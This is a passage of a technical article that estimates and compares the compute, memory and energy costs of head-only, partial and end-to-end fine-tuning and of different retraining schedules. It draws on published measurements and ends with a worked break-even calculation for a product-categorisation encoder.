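
End-to-end fine-tuning did better in most of the comparisons on shifted data, but in several of them by only a few points. Whether a gain that small justifies the update depends on how much extra compute and energy the training uses and how long the gain lasts.

### Counting passes through the network

Let F be the compute needed to run one example forward through the encoder. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about 2F. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W does one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two of the same size in the backward pass, one to find the gradient for W and one to send the error signal to the layer below. For N examples and E epochs, the total compute is as follows.

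| Update | Cost | With 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 3·E·N·F | 30·N·F |
| Head-only, running the encoder every epoch | E·N·F | 10·N·F |
| Head-only, computing the features once | N·F | 1·N·F |

The table leaves out the computation for training the head, which is tiny. Irany and Akwafuo (2026), in *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification*, count 7.08 million weights in each of the 12 blocks of the small version of GPT-2, a language model. Each block does about one multiplication per weight for every token, so a text of 1,024 tokens takes about 87 billion multiplications. A head that maps GPT-2's 768 features to 10,000 labels takes 7.7 million per forward pass. For each example, ten epochs of training that head on stored features therefore take about 0.2% as much computation as one forward pass through GPT-2.

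The compute needed for a partial update depends on where the trainable layers are. Frozen layers below the lowest trainable one need no backward pass, so training only the last of 12 equal blocks takes F + 2F/12, or about 1.17F, per example, where F is the compute for a forward pass. Training only the first block takes about 2.1F, because the error signal must still pass back through the other eleven. That saves at most a third of the compute for training the whole network, and in Huang and colleagues' Raspberry Pi tests the energy saving was 16%. LoRA adapters in every layer take about 2F for the same reason, even if they hold less than 1% of the weights.

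A developer can compute the features once only if the encoder gives the same vector for an example in every epoch. Data augmentation prevents this because it randomly crops, flips or recolours each image every time the image comes up in training. The developer could store vectors for ten altered versions of each image, but that takes ten forward passes per image and removes the saving. Dropout, which zeroes random activations during training, also changes the vectors, so the developer has to switch it off before computing them. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since a million vectors of 768 numbers, at four bytes each, take about 3 GB.

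End-to-end training also needs more memory. The GPU has to keep each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass uses them, whereas with a frozen encoder it can discard them as soon as the next layer has used them. It also stores a gradient for every trainable weight, and optimisers such as Adam keep two running averages for each one. For GPT-2 small, the 124 million weights take about 0.5 GB, and the gradients and averages add another 1.5 GB. If only the last block trains, the gradients and averages add about 85 MB.

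Updating the encoder takes compute beyond training, because every vector computed with the old encoder becomes out of date. Suppose the marketplace fine-tunes for ten epochs on 200,000 labelled listings and also keeps vectors for 10 million old listings, which it uses to find similar products. Training takes the equivalent of 6 million forward passes, and re-encoding the old listings takes 10 million. Mapping old vectors to new ones can replace some of the re-encoding, but it risks the errors described earlier.

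If the search and fraud teams use the same encoder, they also have to refit and retest their heads when it changes. The tests take little compute, but they do take staff time, and a new encoder that improves the category labels may make fraud detection worse. A head-only update leaves the stored vectors and the other teams' heads unchanged.

### How researchers measure energy

A meter at the wall socket records all the power a computer draws, including losses in its power supply. Most studies instead use counters built into the hardware. NVIDIA's software library reports the power draw of a GPU, and Intel processors report theirs through an interface called RAPL. CodeCarbon, a Python package, reads both and estimates memory's energy use from the amount allocated.

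The counters cover a whole device, so any other program running during the experiment adds to the measured energy. Trinci, Magistri and colleagues (2024), in *How green is continual learning, really?*, found that the GPU used about 79% of the energy in training, the CPU 15% and memory 6%. They measured this on a desktop-class machine with one GPU, and the shares may differ on a server with several.

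Wang, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, checked CodeCarbon's energy estimates against a wall meter. The meter's readings were 5.9% higher on average, so they multiplied all of CodeCarbon's figures by 1.059. CodeCarbon also converts energy into carbon emissions using a figure for the local electricity grid. That figure was 55% higher per kilowatt-hour for their server in Pittsburgh than for their other server, which was also in Pennsylvania. Kilowatt-hours are therefore the better unit for comparing training methods.

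### Why energy does not follow the number of trained weights

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of BERT-base, a language model, on eight datasets with a single GPU. The runs used between 0.008 kWh, for one that took 59 seconds, and 0.938 kWh, for one that took nearly two hours. Pretraining the same network on the same machine used 368 kWh, about 392 times as much as the longest run.

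Every run trained the same encoder, so its size can't explain the differences in energy use. Energy use rose with running time and the number of tokens processed, including the padding that makes all texts in a batch equally long. The number of examples predicted energy use poorly. Fine-tuning on 98,000 question-answering examples took 0.537 kWh, while 70,000 film-review sentences took 0.081 kWh. The longest text in a batch averaged 336 tokens for question answering and 40 for the film reviews. A developer can therefore save energy by trimming long texts or by putting texts of similar length in the same batch.

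A smaller encoder lowers F, which reduces the compute needed for every kind of update. Fine-tuning DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, took about half the energy of fine-tuning BERT. However, compressing BERT took 188 kWh, and saving that much energy through fine-tuning alone would take about 400 runs on the largest dataset.

The model in Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, helps explain these results. It splits the energy of one training step into three parts:

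energy = a·C + b·M + E₀

C is the number of arithmetic operations, M is the number of bytes moved between the processor and its memory, E₀ is a fixed overhead, and a and b depend on the hardware. For a transformer with L layers of width d, processing texts of S tokens, C is about 12·L·d² + 3·L·S·d per token. M is roughly proportional to the batch size times S·d·L.

Both terms depend on the size of the network, not on the number of trainable weights, because a frozen layer still has to be loaded from memory and multiplied by every input. M has its own term because a processor draws power while it waits for data, so a step uses some minimum amount of energy even if it involves little arithmetic.

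Training on several GPUs also takes more total GPU time, because the GPUs have to exchange gradients. When each GPU handles different examples, Zoubeirou a Mayaki gives the speedup from n GPUs as n / (1 + 0.005·n^1.266). Eight GPUs are about 7.5 times as fast as one, and 64 are about 33 times as fast. If each GPU draws the same power throughout, the 64-GPU run uses about twice the energy of a single-GPU run. A head trained on stored features needs only one GPU.

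### Measured costs of partial and full updates

Irany and Akwafuo trained GPT-2 small for ten epochs to decide whether a radiology report mentions a definite or possible abnormality. They used 50,000 reports and one A100 GPU, and measured time but not energy.

| What trains | Trainable weights | Minutes | Time relative to head-only | Relative time predicted by counting passes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
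| Head | about 1,500 | 127.9 | 1 | 1 | 67.5% |
| Last block, final normalisation and head | 7.08 million | 149.6 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 91.0% |
| Everything | 124 million | 352.1 | 2.75 | 3 | 96.2% |

The measured times closely match the pass counts. Training the whole network updated 80,000 times as many weights as training the head, but took less than three times as long. In the friendship-prediction study, training the encoder took 2.2 times as long per epoch. This ratio was smaller because both versions also trained a graph network.

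The accuracy figures are less reliable than the times. The text of *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* reports 96.2% for the middle option, but its results table lists that figure for full training. The table is probably right, because a separate set of results also lists 91% for the middle option on this task.

The head-only result may reflect poor fitting. About a third of reports mention an abnormality, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would score about 67%, almost the same as the trained head. Irany and Akwafuo list only one learning rate for the head. Their texts had a fixed length and no augmentation, so they could have stored the features after a single pass of about 13 minutes, then tried dozens of learning rates in less time than their one head-only run took.

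Trinci and colleagues measured the energy used to update ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten and updated the network as each group arrived, usually for 20 epochs. In a harder test, the network learned from six sets of images in different visual styles, such as quick drawings and infographics. The table gives accuracy after the last step and the training energy for the whole sequence.

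| Method | What trains | CIFAR-100 | Energy | Six styles | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on all data so far | Everything | 92.5% | 5.80 kWh | 76.0% | 4.78 kWh |
| Fine-tune on new data only | Everything | 69.1% | 1.07 kWh | 30.7% | 1.43 kWh |
| iCaRL | Everything, with 20 stored images per class | 80.6% | 1.61 kWh | 66.3% | 2.64 kWh |
| L2P | Small added inputs (prompts) and head | 84.8% | 1.26 kWh | 40.4% | 1.68 kWh |
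| RanPAC | A few weights in the first step, then only the head | 90.7% | 0.12 kWh | 67.9% | 0.20 kWh |
| SimpleCIL | Nothing (class prototypes) | 76.1% | 0.02 kWh | 58.0% | 0.03 kWh |

Counting passes also explains most of these figures. Fine-tuning for 20 epochs takes as much compute as 60 forward passes per image, while computing class prototypes takes one. The measured ratios are about 54 and 48, though the prototype figures are so small that rounding affects them. Retraining on all the data so far at each of ten steps means training on 10% of the data, then 20%, and so on, which adds up to 5.5 times the full dataset. The measured energy is 5.4 times that of fine-tuning on new data only.

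L2P trains about a hundredth as many weights as fine-tuning but uses 18% more energy on CIFAR-100. Trinci and colleagues attribute this to its two forward passes for each backward pass, one to choose the prompts and one to make the prediction. The backward pass also has to go through the frozen layers to reach the prompts, so the total is again about 3F.

RanPAC adapts the encoder slightly on the first group of classes and then freezes it. It projects the frozen features into a much larger space and updates the head with a formula similar to DuoCL's least-squares fit. On CIFAR-100 it came within 2 points of full retraining using 2% of the energy. On the six styles it was 8 points behind using 4% of the energy. CIFAR-100 consists of ordinary photographs, like the ImageNet data used for pretraining, so the larger gap on the six styles fits the pattern that a frozen encoder does worse the further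 the new data are from its pretraining data.

Much of the energy used in full retraining comes from repeating it. When Trinci and colleagues split another dataset into 20 steps instead of 10, the energy for full retraining rose from 2.88 to 5.53 kWh, although the images were the same. Fine-tuning on only the new data used nearly the same energy in both cases, 0.52 and 0.55 kWh. A developer who waited for all ten groups of CIFAR-100 to arrive and then trained once would use about 1.1 kWh instead of 5.80, but would have no classifier for the new classes in the meantime.

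Some methods save energy in training but use more for every prediction. Prompt-based methods use about twice the energy per prediction because they run the encoder twice. RanPAC adds only a little, and Trinci and colleagues calculate that it would take more than 10 million predictions for this extra energy to cancel out the training energy saved compared with full retraining. A classifier like Shopify's makes that many predictions in a day. But the calculation used a training set of only tens of thousands of images, and a larger set would take more energy to train on, which would raise the break-even point.

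In the BERT study, fine-tuning on 50,000 film reviews used as much energy as 178,000 single predictions. A service that makes 10 million predictions a day would use that much energy on predictions in under half an hour.

Trinci and colleagues rank methods by a score that combines accuracy A and energy E, 20·log₁₀(A² / E^0.125). Doubling the energy leaves this score unchanged if accuracy rises by about 4.4% in relative terms, for instance from 80% to 83.5%. The exponents are a convention and are not based on what accuracy or energy is worth to a particular business.

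### Rules that weigh retraining against errors

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes CARA, a rule that compares the cost of retraining with the cost of keeping an outdated model. Many teams instead retrain on a fixed schedule or whenever a statistical test detects drift, and neither method accounts for the cost of retraining.

The cost of an outdated model depends on which predictions people ask for. If the marketplace's photographs of lamps have changed but nearly all of this week's new listings are shoes, retraining fixes errors that affect few sellers. CARA therefore gives more weight to errors on recent labelled examples that resemble the inputs now awaiting predictions. For one such input q, the staleness cost is

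(1/|D|) · Σ sim(q, x) · ℓ(x, y)

The sum runs over the recent labelled examples D. The loss ℓ is 1 if the current model misclassifies x and 0 otherwise, and sim falls from 1 towards 0 as x gets further from q. The rule totals this sum over all the inputs, then subtracts the same total computed with the model's training data. The subtraction matters when the inputs have moved into a region that was always hard to classify, because retraining would not help there.

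The developer has to express the retraining cost κ in the same units as the staleness cost. If retraining takes five seconds and κ is 150, the developer is willing to accept 30 misclassified inputs to save one second. The simplest version of CARA retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold. Another version retrains when the total staleness cost since the last retraining passes a threshold, and a third retrains at a fixed interval. The developer chooses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest total cost on past data.

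Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested the rule with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and compared it with the best schedule found in hindsight. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, the threshold version cost 8% more than the best schedule when predicting electricity prices, 6% more for flight delays and 26% more for forest type. ADWIN, a drift detector, cost 286%, 86% and 74% more on the same three tasks.

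This comparison favours CARA, because the total cost includes staleness as CARA defines it. ADWIN's average accuracy was 2 to 14 points higher than CARA's on all three datasets, although the abstract claims better accuracy for CARA. ADWIN also retrained much more often on two of them. A simpler rule, which retrains whenever the current staleness cost exceeds κ, had a total cost 11%, 9% and 26% higher than the best schedule. On real data, most of the benefit therefore came from simply comparing the two costs, and tuning the threshold on past data added little.

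Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, use a cost based on actual errors. Suppose the model makes N predictions in each period, each mistake costs e, and each retraining costs c. Over T periods with R retrainings,

total cost = e·N · (α·R + sum of the error rates in each period), where α = c / (e·N)

The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If the marketplace makes a million predictions a month, a mistake costs one cent and retraining costs $500, then α is 0.05. Retraining saves money if it lowers the monthly error rates by a total of more than 5 percentage points before the next retraining, for instance by 1 point in each of six months.

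They also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile:

R ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the largest change in any period's error rate that training one period later can cause. With 12 months and L = 0.01, the limit rules out retraining only if α exceeds 1.21, meaning that one retraining costs more than getting every prediction wrong for a month. The limit is therefore usually too loose to settle whether to retrain.

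The UPF method forecasts error rates instead. The developer fits a simple regression to the later accuracy of past models, perhaps 10 to 20 of them. The regression predicts the error of any model, including ones not yet trained, from its training date, the test date, the gap between the two and statistics of the shift. The developer retrains now if doing so lowers the 95th percentile of the forecast total cost. Using a high percentile guards against noisy forecasts.

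On the electricity data, with α = 0.1, UPF retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while CARA retrained 0.33 times and reached 66%. The best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. With α = 0.9, the best schedule never retrained, and UPF almost never did. The drift detector ADWIN retrained about once in both cases because it doesn't factor in cost.

UPF had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, though some of its leads were very small. CARA's cost was slightly lower on the seventh, flight delays. UPF's largest lead was on photographs of wild animals, the only test that used a pretrained vision encoder with a linear layer on top. Its cost was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for the next best method and 2.50 for the best schedule, but this result comes from only three trials.

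Both rules treat retraining as a single action with one figure for compute and energy use. A developer choosing between a head-only and an end-to-end update needs separate forecasts of compute, energy and accuracy for each.

### The energy of different schedules

Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, measured how much energy different retraining schedules used for three systems that predict failures of hard drives or computing jobs. They used random forests, which have no encoder, so their results are about when to retrain and on how much data. They compared fixed schedules with retraining only when a test, which needs no labels, found that the new inputs were distributed differently from the training inputs.

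| System | Fixed schedule | With the best drift detector | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives, monthly for 6 months | 6.3 kJ | 5.9 kJ | 6% |
| Alibaba jobs, weekly for 1 month | 191.3 kJ | 106.9 kJ | 44% |
| Google jobs, daily for 2 weeks | 427.0 kJ | 393.7 kJ | 8% |

The detectors used less than 4% of the energy. But the table shows the best of three detectors for each system, and a developer would not know in advance which one that is. The best detector on the Google data detected no drift in the Alibaba data, so it triggered no retraining and the model's ranking score (ROC AUC) was at least 4 points lower. The best detector on the Alibaba data raised so many alarms on the Google data that using it took more energy than retraining every day.

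Training only on recent data instead of the full history used up to 25% less energy. The ranking score was the same for hard drives, 1 point higher for Alibaba jobs and up to 1.5 points lower for Google jobs. This saving may not carry over to neural networks, because a random forest rebuilt on recent data lacks the old examples, while an encoder that continues training on recent data also risks catastrophic forgetting.

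Daily retraining on the Google data would use about 3 kWh a year. One update schedule for a large language model can use more than that on a single sequence of changes. Wolf, Rani and Gall (2026), in *Temporal Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Code Comprehension*, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, to answer questions about 12 Python projects as their code changed. They divided each project's history into ten slices.

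| Schedule | Accuracy | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred: one update after the last slice | 44.2% | 1.07 hours | 1.28 kWh |
| Retrained from the starting model at every slice, on all data so far | 43.0% | 6.99 hours | 7.30 kWh |
| Their method, TAFT: a small update at every slice | 64.8% | 2.76 hours | 3.50 kWh |

Retraining at every slice used 5.7 times the energy of the single deferred update, close to the factor of 5.5 expected for ten equal slices, and was no more accurate. TAFT was much more accurate, but besides using a different schedule, it trains the model to prefer the current answer over the outdated one and mixes in questions whose answers have not changed. When Wolf and colleagues kept the small updates but trained only on current answers, accuracy was 43.3%. So all three schedules gave about the same accuracy with ordinary training, and TAFT's lead came from what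 it trained on.

Waiting still has a drawback that the deferred model's score leaves out. That model trained only after the last change, so users would have received outdated answers in the meantime. An immediate update is valuable mostly because it avoids those answers. None of the versions trained only the head, so the experiment did not test whether a head-only update, which takes less compute, would have been enough.

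### Working out the break-even point

A developer can compare a head-only and an end-to-end update by taking one pass over the labelled examples, N·F, as the unit of cost. With ten epochs, end-to-end fine-tuning costs 30 units and training a head on stored features costs 1, a difference of 29. Suppose that training the encoder gives 3 more points of accuracy, and that each point is worth 0.5 units a day to the marketplace because fewer listings end up in the wrong category. Then

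break-even time = 29 / (3 × 0.5) ≈ 19 days

The end-to-end update recovers its extra cost of 29 units after 19 days if the gain holds steady for that long. If the gain shrinks steadily to zero over 30 days, it totals 22.5 units and never covers that cost. If the gain halves at regular intervals, the update recovers its cost only if each halving takes more than about 13 days. A team that trains a new model from the original encoder every two weeks would not recover the cost, though it might if each update built on the last and kept part of the gain.

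Updating the encoder may also require re-encoding the stored listings. With 200,000 labelled listings and 10 million stored ones, re-encoding adds 50 units, and the break-even time rises from 19 days to 53. If the marketplace gets ten times as many new listings a day, each point is worth 5 units a day and the break-even time falls to about 5 days. If the 3-point gain was measured on a small test set and the true gain is only 1 point, all these times triple.

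For a model of moderate size, electricity is unlikely to be the deciding cost. One pass over CIFAR-100 with a ViT-B/16 took about 0.02 kWh, so 29 passes take about 0.6 kWh, or 12 cents at an assumed 20 cents per kWh. Regol and colleagues point out that retraining also involves collecting and cleaning data, paying experts to deploy the model and accepting the risk of a new model. If an end-to-end update takes an engineer even a few more hours because other teams have to retest their heads, that time costs many times more than the electricity. The developer should therefore convert all these costs into the same units before calculating the break-even time.

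Since the head-only update takes little compute, it makes sense to run it first and use its accuracy as the baseline. A trial of end-to-end fine-tuning on a tenth of the labelled data then takes 3 units and gives a rough estimate of the gain. The estimate will often be too low, because end-to-end fine-tuning tends to benefit more from extra labels than a new head does, as in Lin and colleagues' wildlife experiment.
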